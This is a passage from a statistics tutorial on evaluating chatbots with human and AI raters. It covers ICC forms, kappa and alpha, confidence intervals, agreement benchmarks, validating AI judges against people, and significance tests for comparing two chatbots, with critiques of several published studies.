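The ICC is a share of variance, so it suits sliders and other numerical scores. Many researchers also use it for five-point scales, which treats the steps between points as equal. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) distinguishes six forms, one for each combination of three assumptions about the raters and two kinds of reliability, that of a single rater and that of the average of several raters.

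The textbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* reprints Shrout and Fleiss's example, in which four raters score six subjects:

| Subject | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 |

All four raters gave subject 5 their highest score, alone or tied, but rater 2 was far stricter than rater 1. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits the variance in the scores into 2.56 for differences between subjects, 5.24 for differences in raters' strictness, and 1.02 for everything else.

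The absolute-agreement ICC counts differences in strictness as error, so for a single rater it is 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02) = 0.29. The consistency ICC leaves them out, which gives 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02) = 0.71. For the average of four raters, we divide the error by four, because individual errors partly cancel out. Absolute agreement then becomes 2.56 / (2.56 + 6.26/4) = 0.62, and consistency becomes 0.91.

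| Form | When it applies | Single rater | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | Each item has a different random set of raters. | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | The same raters score every item, and the level of the scores matters. | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Two-way, consistency | The same raters score every item, and only differences between items matter. | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The same 24 scores could thus give a reliability of 0.17 or 0.91. The one-way values are included for comparison, but they would be the wrong choice here because all four raters scored everyone. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count up to ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used.

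The averaged form of the ICC is appropriate only if the study's conclusions are based on average ratings. In Li and colleagues' grading-scale experiment, the ICC on the 0–5 scale was 0.957 for the average of 12 students. For one student it is about 0.65, so a team planning to use a single rater could not rely on the higher figure.

### Does a stricter rater count as disagreement?

Suppose rater 1 gives four conversations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater 2 gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They see exactly the same differences between the conversations, but rater 2 is always one point stricter. The measures treat this very differently:

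| Measure | Value | Is constant strictness a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.28 | Yes |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 | Yes |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.71 | Yes |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rater | 0.77 | Yes |
| ICC, consistency, single rater | 1.00 | No |

Correlations between raters, such as the Kendall's τ in the *F-Actor* study, would also be 1.00. So would Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is easy to confuse with Krippendorff's alpha.

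Alpha and absolute agreement are close here because alpha with squared differences estimates the one-way ICC, as Hughes (2022) shows in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*. The one-way ICC cannot separate raters' strictness from other errors. Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979) had already shown, in *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets*, that Fleiss' kappa and the one-way ICC are the same when there are many items.

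The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on how the scores will be used. Consistency is enough for comparing A with B in the two-chatbot study, because every rater scores both. The team should report absolute agreement if it wants to know whether a chatbot's average is above 4, or if each rater sees only some of the conversations.

### Choosing a measure

The most recent general guide to agreement measures for language research is a review by James (2026), *Counting on Consensus*. James advises researchers to choose a measure by the type of data, the number of raters and whether ratings are missing. James also advises them to describe how the ratings were distributed and where raters disagreed, since a single coefficient shows neither.

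Hayes and Krippendorff correctly match nominal alpha for two raters with Scott's pi, which alpha approaches as the number of items grows. James's review incorrectly equates it with Cohen's kappa when no ratings are missing. In the example with 30 and 70 flags, alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31.

For the coherence scores in the two-chatbot study, ordinal alpha is a good main measure because it takes the order of the five scores into account and can still be calculated if a rater skips a conversation. The team will compare averages of three raters, so it could also report the consistency ICC for that average. For the safety flags, Fleiss' kappa and nominal alpha are equally suitable if every rater answers for every conversation. Both can be low when flags are rare, a problem that Gwet's AC1 was designed to reduce. Percentage agreement is worth reporting alongside any of these figures.

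### Confidence intervals for agreement

An agreement figure from a few dozen conversations could have been quite different with other conversations. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If a team repeated its study many times, about 95% of intervals calculated in this way should contain the true value. The bootstrap produces one by imitating new samples of conversations:

1. Draw as many items as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps all its ratings.
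2. Calculate kappa or alpha for this new set.
3. Repeat both steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the interval.

One draw from the six dialogues might be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. It leaves out dialogue 6, on which all three raters disagreed, and gives a kappa of 0.66. Another might be 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6, with a kappa of 0.29. In the two-chatbot study, the team should draw scenarios, each with both of its conversations, rather than single conversations, because a scenario that makes one chatbot's conversation hard to judge may do the same for the other's.

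Using the steps above, Zapf and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for kappa and alpha contained the true value close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 items. An earlier bootstrap by Krippendorff keeps the expected disagreement fixed and draws pairs of ratings instead of whole items. In a test with 100 items, its intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Hayes and Krippendorff used it on five people's ratings of the tone of 40 newspaper articles and got an ordinal alpha of 0.76. Their interval, from 0.71 to 0.81, is probably too narrow.

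Even the better bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow for very small studies, because its samples contain many duplicates. For these studies, Hughes recommends the jackknife, which estimates uncertainty from how much the result changes when each item is left out in turn. For example, in a dataset of Krippendorff's with 12 items and four raters, nominal alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.86 when Hughes removed one item to which the raters had given four different codes.

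Researchers can also use a formula for the standard error of Fleiss' kappa, but many have used the wrong one. A 1979 formula is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero, yet Gwet found it in common statistical software and in published confidence intervals. In Gwet's simulations with 10 to 50 items, 95% confidence intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for intervals from Gwet's own formula.

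In the six-dialogue example, the old formula gives a standard error of 0.17 and Gwet's gives 0.28. The interval from Gwet's formula runs from −0.30 to above 1, the highest possible value. Six dialogues are enough to demonstrate the arithmetic, but they provide almost no information about how well these raters agree.

Some papers report a p-value for agreement instead of a confidence interval. The p-value tests only whether raters agree more than they would by chance, which is a very low standard. The York notes describe ten analysts who sorted 40 statements into three categories. Their kappa of 0.43 was almost 20 standard errors above zero, so chance could not explain their agreement, but they still disagreed about many statements. James therefore considers the interval more informative.

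These intervals don't measure how much agreement would vary with other raters, because the bootstrap resamples the conversations but keeps the same three people, who may happen to think alike. To find out whether their agreement is typical, the team would have to give some of the conversations to other raters with the same qualifications and training.

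## What level of agreement is good enough?

The level of agreement a study needs depends on how its ratings will be used. The same kappa can be high enough for comparing two chatbots' averages but far too low for deciding whether one conversation is dangerous. Researchers often look up their kappa in a table of labels such as "fair" or "substantial", but these labels don't account for that difference.

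### Where the verbal labels come from

The best-known labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

Labels for kappa values, such as "fair", were chosen to keep the wording consistent in a single example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, both read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients and sorted them into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa was 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans. Both values count as "fair", although the neurologists agreed on fewer than half of the patients.

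Landis and Koch described their cut-offs for kappa as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example in their paper. Later researchers turned them into a general standard.

Other guides have different cut-offs. Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published bands for the ICC in 1994, and Koo and Li later proposed stricter ones. The statistician Douglas Altman slightly adapted the Landis and Koch bands, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* notes. A value of 0.65 gets a different verdict depending on the guide:

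| Guide | Measure | Bands | Verdict on 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Slight to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80, then almost perfect | Substantial |
| Altman | Kappa | Poor to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, good to 0.80, then very good | Good |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Poor below 0.40, fair to 0.59, good to 0.74, then excellent | Good |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Poor below 0.50, moderate to 0.75, good to 0.90, then excellent | Moderate |
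| Krippendorff | Alpha | Unreliable below 0.667, tentative to 0.80, then reliable | Unreliable |

The guides conflict even when the measures they were written for give nearly the same value. Fleiss' kappa, alpha and the one-way ICC do so when raters answer yes or no about many items, so the same set of safety flags could receive every label in the table, depending on the guide.

The choice of measure can change the label for a study's agreement, even under one set of cut-offs. In the Landis and Koch bands, the pathologists' agreement on cell growth goes from "slight" to "almost perfect" when alpha is calculated for ordered instead of unordered levels. James mentions a proposal to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and compare a study's agreement with the agreement found when the same task is repeated.

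### A "substantial" kappa from ten conversations

A verbal label also hides how uncertain the agreement figure is. *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI plays the user and another grades the chatbot. To check whether the simulated users were believable, three graduate students each rated ten conversations from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, including naturalness. *CoReflect* reports an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, calls it "substantial agreement" and concludes that the ratings reflect a shared assessment rather than random variation. The kappas for the three dimensions are 0.72, 0.65 and 0.61, which average 0.66, not 0.68, and the paper gives no confidence interval.

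An invented set of ratings can show roughly how wide the interval would be. Suppose the 30 ratings for one dimension are 14 fives, ten fours and six threes, which matches the mean of 4.27 and standard deviation of 0.78 that the team reports for naturalness. If the students all agree on seven conversations and split two to one on the other three, kappa is 0.68. Gwet's formula then gives a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.98, which runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". Changing one rating, so that a unanimous 4, 4, 4 became 4, 4, 5, would lower kappa to 0.57 and its label to "moderate".

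The interval for *CoReflect* depends on the individual ratings, and averaging three dimensions may narrow it somewhat. But the same three students rated the same ten conversations on all three dimensions, so their ratings provide much less information than ratings of 30 separate conversations would. The students were probably not guessing, but the result shows little beyond that.

### High agreement for single labels, less for averages

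According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. Decisions about single items require the most agreement. For example, a team might use the safety flags to choose which conversations to show to a doctor, or as correct answers for training an automatic filter. Correct flags on other items don't make up for the harm a wrong flag causes in these uses.

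Raters can disagree often even when kappa is high. If two raters each flag half of the conversations, they disagree on 20% of them at a kappa of 0.60 and on 10% at 0.80. A team that needs dependable labels for individual conversations should aim for a kappa of at least 0.80, or collect more ratings of each conversation and have experts settle the disputed ones.

A comparison of chatbots' averages needs much less agreement, because random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of K raters:

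reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater. To see why, suppose r is 0.27. Real differences between conversations then make up 27% of the variance in one rater's scores, and errors make up the other 73%. Averaging three raters leaves the real differences unchanged but divides the error variance by three, to 24.3. The reliability is now 27 / (27 + 24.3), or 0.53. With ten raters it is 0.79.

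| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The formula also explains why, in the study by Müller and colleagues, the average score from about five outsiders was much more reliable than one outsider's score.

These figures apply to the score of a single conversation. A chatbot's average combines many conversations, so rater error shrinks further. Suppose the coherence scores in the two-chatbot study have a standard deviation of 1 point and a single-rater reliability of 0.27. For one conversation with three raters, the typical rater error is √(0.73/3), or 0.49 points, which is too large for ranking individual conversations. For a chatbot's average over 100 such conversations, the typical error is √(0.73/300), or about 0.05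 points. A difference of 0.3 points between the chatbots would then be much larger than the raters' random errors, even though most guides would call the raters' agreement poor or fair. The choice of scenarios adds uncertainty that extra raters cannot reduce.

### What averaging cannot remove

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. Adding raters makes the average rating more precise but does not remove a bias they share. Suppose every rater gives long conversations 0.4 extra points for coherence, and chatbot A's conversations are long in 80 of 100 scenarios and chatbot B's in 30. A then gains 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2 points on B from length alone, whether the team uses three raters or three hundred.

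A shared bias can also raise agreement, because it leads all the raters to give the same conversations higher scores. The formula counts these shared errors as real differences between conversations, so they inflate the reliability estimate.

Averages also hide disagreement among raters. A conversation scored 5, 5 and 2 has the same average as one scored 4, 4 and 4, but the first may contain a fault that only one rater noticed.

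### High agreement does not prove validity

Raters can agree closely while measuring the wrong thing. James points out that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do the same by pushing raters towards superficial judgments. Suppose the team in the two-chatbot study told raters to flag a conversation only if the chatbot recommends a specific dose in milligrams. The raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would also pass a chatbot that tells the user with the headache to double the usual dose.

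A computer rule is the extreme case of agreement, since it always gives the same answer. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots as mathematics tutors for simulated students who held a mistaken belief, for example about fractions. After each dialogue, the student tried a new problem. The team scored the same 2,250 dialogues in three ways. An exact match with the correct answer gave a success rate of 42.1%, a more tolerant numerical check gave 45.8%, and an AI judge that also credited paraphrases and sound reasoning gave 81.3%.

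Three human raters assessed 100 of the better-quality dialogues and, by majority vote, judged 88% successful. Under the exact-match rule, 52% were successful, and the rule's kappa with the majority vote was only 0.18. The rule always gives the same result for the same dialogue, but it measures something different from what the raters meant by understanding.

The mismatch came mostly from different definitions of success. In 949 dialogues, the student failed the exact match but satisfied the AI judge. In 222 of these, the student's answer was numerically correct but in the wrong form. The other 727 also failed the numerical check, so whether they count as successes depends on how much credit reasoning deserves. Agreement statistics cannot determine that, or show that real students would learn as much as simulated ones.

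### Checking an AI judge against people

Researchers who use an AI judge usually report how well it agrees with human raters. This figure means little unless they also report how well the raters agree with each other. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 against people is about as good as another human rater if people agree with each other at 0.60, but clearly worse if they agree at 0.90. If people hardly agree at all, there is no stable human standard to compare the judge with.

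*CoReflect* doesn't report the second comparison. Agreement between its AI judge and individual raters rose from 0.44 to 0.59 (quadratic weighted kappa) as the system rewrote its scoring rubric over three rounds. The judge may have improved, or the clearer rubric may have also made the raters agree more with each other. The raters' kappa of 0.68 can't show which happened, because it comes from the separate check of the simulated users.

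*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both how well an AI judge agreed with people and how well the people agreed with each other. The study looked at how a chatbot's answers change when the user asks it to act as, say, a cardiologist. The AI judge scored answers with a checklist, and three people applied the same checklist to 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answer came from a chatbot with a role. The judge's kappa with the three people was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, while the people's kappa with each other was 0.62. Overall, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

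Agreement between the judge and individual raters depended strongly on the dimension. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 for how well an answer reflected the assigned role, and from 0.06 to 0.51 for consistency of style. The researchers therefore calculated effect sizes for expert depth and completeness of procedures, where agreement was high. Where agreement was moderate, they interpreted only the direction of the effect, and they used two of the style dimensions only for description. A single overall kappa would have hidden the low agreement on some dimensions.

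#### One rater or a majority?

A fair comparison of AI judges with human raters must measure both against the same kind of human score. In *MisconceptDialogue*, the average kappa between two raters was 0.51 on the better dialogues and 0.55 on borderline ones, while four AI judges had kappas of 0.74 to 0.91 with the majority vote of the three raters. These higher kappas don't by themselves show that the judges are better than people, because a majority vote contains fewer random errors than one person's answer and is therefore easier to agree with.

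A simple model shows the size of this advantage. Suppose half of the dialogues are successes and each rater is right 86% of the time, with independent errors. The kappa between two raters is then 0.52. The majority of three raters is right 95% of the time, so the kappa between that majority and a fourth, equally accurate rater is 0.64. The judges in *MisconceptDialogue* were all above 0.64, so they probably matched the consensus better than a typical person would. But it is fairer to compare them with a figure nearer 0.64 than 0.51. The real dialogues were also less evenly split between successes and failures than this model assumes.

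*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots act on needs that a user has only implied. Seventeen raters and an AI judge marked replies as pass, partial or fail. Agreement among the raters, measured by ordinal alpha, was 0.69. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.59 with the majority rating and 0.50 with individual ratings. Alpha and weighted kappa are similar enough to suggest that the judge agreed with the raters less than the raters agreed with each other.

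The summary of *ProactBench* describes agreement with the judge as "substantial" and cites kappas of 0.69 and 0.59. However, 0.69 is the agreement among the raters. Agreement with the judge is 0.59, which is "moderate" in the Landis and Koch bands. Because that figure is based on only 45 replies, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 0.79. For one type of reply, with only 14 examples, kappa was 0.40 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.84.

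The study also excluded one rater under a rule, set in advance, that removed anyone whose kappa with the judge was below 0.10. Excluding one rater probably changed little, but a check of an AI judge should not select its raters by their agreement with that judge.

#### Good agreement can still give the wrong comparison

Kappa summarises disagreements without showing whether they favour one chatbot. In *ProactBench*, the judge agreed best with people on replies given after the user's task was finished, with a kappa of 0.79. On these replies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 percentage points when the judge was GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 still came first when the team rescored a sample of dialogues with other judges, but its lead was only 8.2 points with Claude-Opus-4.7 and 5.0 points with Kimi-K2.6.

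The direction of a small effect can change with the choice of AI judge. The judge used by Ji, Lee and colleagues agreed with people on factual correctness with kappas of 0.69 to 0.80. Its scores showed that assigning a role made answers slightly more correct, as did scores from a Gemini judge, but scores from GPT and Claude judges showed the opposite. A team should therefore repeat its main comparison with a judge from another company and, if it has the resources, compare the human and AI scores separately for each chatbot.

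#### A formal test for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) turns the comparison between a judge and human raters into a statistical test. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that person's are closer to those of the remaining raters. If rater 1 gives a conversation a 2 for coherence, and raters 2 and 3 and the judge all give it a 4, the judge does better than rater 1 on that conversation.

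The team repeats this for every conversation and tests whether the judge does at least as well as rater 1, with a small allowance in the judge's favour because it is cheaper. The team then repeats the test for raters 2 and 3, leaving each out in turn. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half or more of the raters, given the allowance. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that models could replace human raters in some cases, depending partly on the wording of the instructions.

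The original test requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to studies in which raters differ from item to item. It repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one rating with the AI judge's, and checks whether agreement in the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task. An AI judge that passes the test on coherence ratings therefore needs a separate test before it replaces a human rater on safety.

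## How do you test whether one chatbot is better than another?

Suppose A's coherence scores in the two-chatbot study average 0.20 points higher than B's. The team can use a significance test to judge whether this lead could be due to chance. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) cites surveys in which only about a third of studies of language systems reported a significance test.

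### A paired t-test step by step

The team first averages the three raters' scores for each conversation. It then subtracts B's average from A's in each scenario, which gives 100 differences, such as 0.67 for the boiler and −1.67 for the headache. Suppose these differences have an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The test then takes four steps:

1. The standard error is 0.9/√100 = 0.09. This is the typical amount by which the average would vary from one set of 100 scenarios to another.
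2. Dividing the lead by the standard error gives t = 0.20/0.09 = 2.22.
3. If the chatbots were really equal, t would be at least this far from zero, in either direction, in about 3% of such studies. The p-value is therefore about 0.03.
4. The 95% confidence interval is 0.20 ± 1.98 × 0.09, or 0.02 to 0.38.

By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so A's lead is significant. The p-value is not a 3% chance that the chatbots are equal, because its calculation assumes that they are. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows that A's true lead could be too small to notice or as large as nearly 0.4 points.

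### Why 300 ratings are not 300 independent results

Each of the three raters scored both chatbots on every scenario, so the table also contains 300 differences between a rater's scores for A and B. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.3. A team that enters all 300 into the t-test gets a standard error of 1.3/√300 = 0.075, a t of 2.67 and a p-value of about 0.008. The evidence now looks much stronger, although the team has collected no new data.

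The t-test assumes that the differences are independent, but these are not. If B writes the wrong day in the tenant's letter, all three raters see the same mistake and mark it down, so one mistake counts three times. If 300 raters scored a single scenario about a boiler, the team would know very precisely how the chatbots compare on boilers, but not how they compare on anything else.

The error gets worse as raters agree more. In this example, the correlation between two raters' differences is about 0.22, and the correct standard error is 1.2 times the wrong one. If the raters agreed perfectly, it would be √3, or about 1.73, times the wrong one. Averaging over the raters first avoids the problem, because each scenario then counts once. Ten replies from one conversation are also not ten independent tests of the chatbot, because they share a user, a topic and any earlier mistakes.

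### Choosing a test

The right test depends mainly on whether both chatbots responded to the same scenarios and whether the team treats the scores as quantities that can be added and averaged.

| Test | Design | What it compares | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Same scenarios for both chatbots | Average difference per scenario | Scenarios are independent, and their number is large enough for the average to vary in a bell-shaped way. |
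| Unpaired t-test | Different scenarios for each chatbot | The two averages | As above, and the two sets of conversations are unrelated. |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Same scenarios | Ranks of the differences | The sizes of the differences can be ranked, and without an effect they are symmetrical around zero. |
| Mann-Whitney | Different scenarios | Ranks of all the scores | The two sets of conversations are unrelated. |
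| Permutation test | Either | Any summary, such as the average | If the chatbots did not differ, swapping their names would change nothing. |
| Bootstrap | Either | Any summary | The sample resembles the population and is not tiny. |
| Sign test | Same scenarios, or side-by-side choices | Number of wins | Scenarios are independent. |

An unpaired test on paired data wastes information. Suppose each chatbot's 100 average scores have a standard deviation of 0.75. An unpaired t-test does not account for some scenarios being hard for both chatbots, so its standard error is √(0.75²/100 + 0.75²/100) = 0.106. The lead of 0.20 then has a p-value of 0.06, instead of 0.03 with the paired test.

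The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the differences with ranks. Suppose A's leads in five scenarios are 0.33, 0.67, −1.00, 1.33 and 1.67. We rank them by size from 1 to 5, ignoring the signs. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 12, and the one negative difference has rank 3. If each sign were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of signs, so p is 0.31. One extreme scenario affects this test less than it affects a t-test, because the largest difference has rank 5 however large it is.

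The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, ranks the scores of all conversations together and compares the average ranks of the two chatbots. Two chatbots can have the same median and still differ in their average ranks, for example if one gets more fives and the same number of low scores. The test is therefore not a test of medians, though many researchers describe it as one.

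A permutation test starts from the assumption that A and B do not differ. The names on the two conversations in each scenario would then be arbitrary, and swapping them would reverse the sign of the difference. A computer reverses the signs at random, calculates the new average and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as 0.20. A very small study can establish little with this test. Five scenarios allow only 32 combinations of signs, and even if A wins all five, two of the 32 (all positive and all negative) are equally extreme, so p cannot fall below 0.06.

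The sign test suits side-by-side choices. If the chatbots were equally good, the result in each scenario would be like a coin toss. Winning 60 of 100 scenarios gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, while winning 61 gives 0.035. The usual version of the test leaves out ties, so the team should report how many there were. If three raters choose in each scenario, their majority choice counts as one result, for the same reason that their scores do.

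The sign test also works for scores, but it ignores the size of the differences. If A has the higher median score in 53 scenarios, B has it in 37, and 10 are tied, the p-value is about 0.11. A team could therefore get a significant t-test and a non-significant sign test from the same ratings, so it should decide which test to use before seeing the data.

### Resampling whole conversations

The bootstrap works the same way for a difference between chatbots as it did for kappa, except that the computer calculates A's lead for each new set of scenarios. In the two-chatbot study, the result would be close to the t-test's interval of 0.02 to 0.38. The bootstrap is more useful when there is no simple formula for the interval, as with the difference between two medians.

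If the computer drew single ratings, it would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026), a study of five methods for giving a chatbot a personality, avoided this by drawing whole dialogues, each with all its ratings. It did this 10,000 times to calculate the confidence intervals. Fifty-nine crowdworkers had made 984 evaluations of 50 dialogues, about twenty per dialogue. They rated how natural each dialogue was and judged which of its two speakers showed more of a trait, such as being outgoing.

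The almost one thousand evaluations covered only ten dialogues per method. Suppose one method's naturalness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25, and the averages of its ten dialogues have a standard deviation of 12. Treating its roughly 197 ratings as independent gives a standard error of 25/√197 = 1.8 points. Treating the ten dialogues as the independent units gives 12/√10 = 3.8 points, so the confidence interval should be about twice as wide. With only ten dialogues, even that interval is probably too narrow.

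The study also used the same ten combinations of topic and personality for all five methods. To compare two methods, it would be better to draw combinations and keep both dialogues from each one together.

Cho and colleagues report that their method had the highest accuracy on traits, 78.7% against 78.5% for the next best. Each figure is based on fewer than 200 judgments, so a single answer changes it by about half a percentage point, and the two methods are effectively tied. The methods differed far more in naturalness. Simply describing the personality in the prompt scored 74.4, their method 67.8 and the least natural method 20.2.

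### The dispute over averaging

Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5, but the coherence rubric gives no reason to believe this. A conversation gets a 4 instead of a 5 for one harmless slip, but a 2 instead of a 3 if the chatbot lost track of something essential and never recovered.

Suppose chatbot A scores 5 in 60% of its conversations and 2 in the rest, while chatbot B scores 4 in 60% and 3 in the rest. A's average is 3.8 and B's is 3.6. If the team decided that the step between 2 and 3 should count double, it could recode the five scores as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. A's average would then be 4.4 and B's would be 4.6, so B would rank higher even though the raters' judgments had not changed.

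The p-value can also change with the numbers used to code the answers. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) gives an invented example in which two pet owners and two people without pets say how satisfied they are with life. With the answers coded from 1 to 4, a t-test gives p = 0.106. Coding them as 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002 keeps their order but lowers p to less than 0.001. The Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.33 both times because it uses only the order.

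Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, make the broadest case against averaging ratings. They assume that each answer reflects a continuous underlying opinion, and show that comparing average scores can indicate a difference where none exists, miss a real one or even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several items does not fix these problems. They also searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert, and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the steps on the scale as equal.

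#### The case for averaging

Williams points out that the t-test makes assumptions about distributions and errors, but not about the type of scale. Unequal steps between ratings can lead to violations of those assumptions, but don't always. Researchers may also want a conclusion about the scores they used. If a team has published its rubric and its 1-to-5 coding, it may not matter what result other numbers, such as 1,000 and 1,002, would give.

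Simulations suggest that using a t-test on five-point ratings usually does little harm in practice. *Five-Point Likert Items* (De Winter and Dodou, 2010) defined 14 patterns of answers to a single five-point item, such as mostly neutral or split between the extremes. The study drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each of 98 combinations and applied both the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test. The tests' chances of detecting a difference were within ten percentage points of each other in all but a few combinations. When both samples came from the same pattern, each test gave a false alarm at most 8% of the time, compared with the intended 5%.

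In one of the exceptions, 40% of answers in the first pattern were rated five and 15% were rated one, while in the second pattern half were rated three and almost none were rated one. With 200 answers from each, the t-test missed the difference 71% of the time and the Mann-Whitney test only 9%. The averages are close, at 3.70 and 3.54, but an answer drawn from the first pattern is rated higher than one from the second 49% of the time and lower only 30% of the time. The first pattern could describe a chatbot that is often brilliant and sometimes terrible. Both tests are valid, but they give its failures different weight.

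These simulations offer some reassurance, but they used unpaired samples and checked for false alarms only when both chatbots' ratings followed identical patterns. Two chatbots with the same average rating but a different spread could produce more false alarms.

#### Ranks do not always avoid the problem

Some researchers switch to rank-based tests to avoid arithmetic with ordinal scores, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test still subtracts the scores and then ranks the differences. Deciding whether the difference between 5 and 4 is smaller than the difference between 4 and 2 requires knowing how large the steps on the scale are. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) examined 94 papers on human-computer interaction from 2024. Of 527 tests on ordinal data, 319 treated the steps as meaningful quantities. These included 61 signed-rank tests, some of which followed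 another test that had avoided this assumption.

According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that single items should not be averaged but still disagree about totals of several items. But de Winter and Dodou's results are about single items, so the agreement is hardly complete.

#### Checking the whole distribution

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, regard the choice between averages and ranks as secondary, because they think either comparison is meaningful only if one group is ahead across the whole scale. They illustrate this with invented answers from Marines and college students about how often they feel sad. Forty per cent of the Marines say never, against 5% of the students, so the students look sadder on average. But 30% of the Marines say always, against 20% of the students, so no single summary describes the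 difference well.

A team can check for this by calculating, for each score, the share of conversations that reached at least that score. In the example with the recoded scores, all of B's conversations reached a 3, compared with only 60% of A's, but 60% of A's reached a 5 and none of B's did. Neither chatbot has the higher share at every score, so the winner depends on how low a value the team gives a 2. If A's share is at least as high as B's at every score, A's average is at least as high under any coding that keeps the scores in order. The shares come from a sample, so a small reversal at some scores may be due to chance. Schnuerch and colleagues provide a formal test for this.

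For the two-chatbot study, averaging is defensible if the shares do not cross. If they cross, the team should publish the full distributions and explain which failures it considers serious, because a more sophisticated test would not determine that.

### A model with scenarios and raters

Averaging over the raters is simple, but it hides how they differ, and it can mislead when each rater sees only some of the conversations. A mixed-effects model uses every single score and estimates the different sources of variation together. For the two-chatbot study, it can be written as

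score = μ + β·x + scenario + conversation + rater + preference·x + error,

where x is ½ for chatbot A and −½ for chatbot B.

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| μ | Gives the overall average score. |
| β | Gives A's lead over B, which is the answer the team wants. |
| Scenario | Allows for scenarios that are hard or easy for both chatbots. |
| Conversation | Allows for one chatbot doing unusually well or badly in one scenario, which affects all its raters. |
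| Rater | Allows for strict and lenient raters. |
| Preference | Allows for a rater who likes A's style more, or less, than other raters do. |
| Error | Covers everything else, such as a moment of inattention. |

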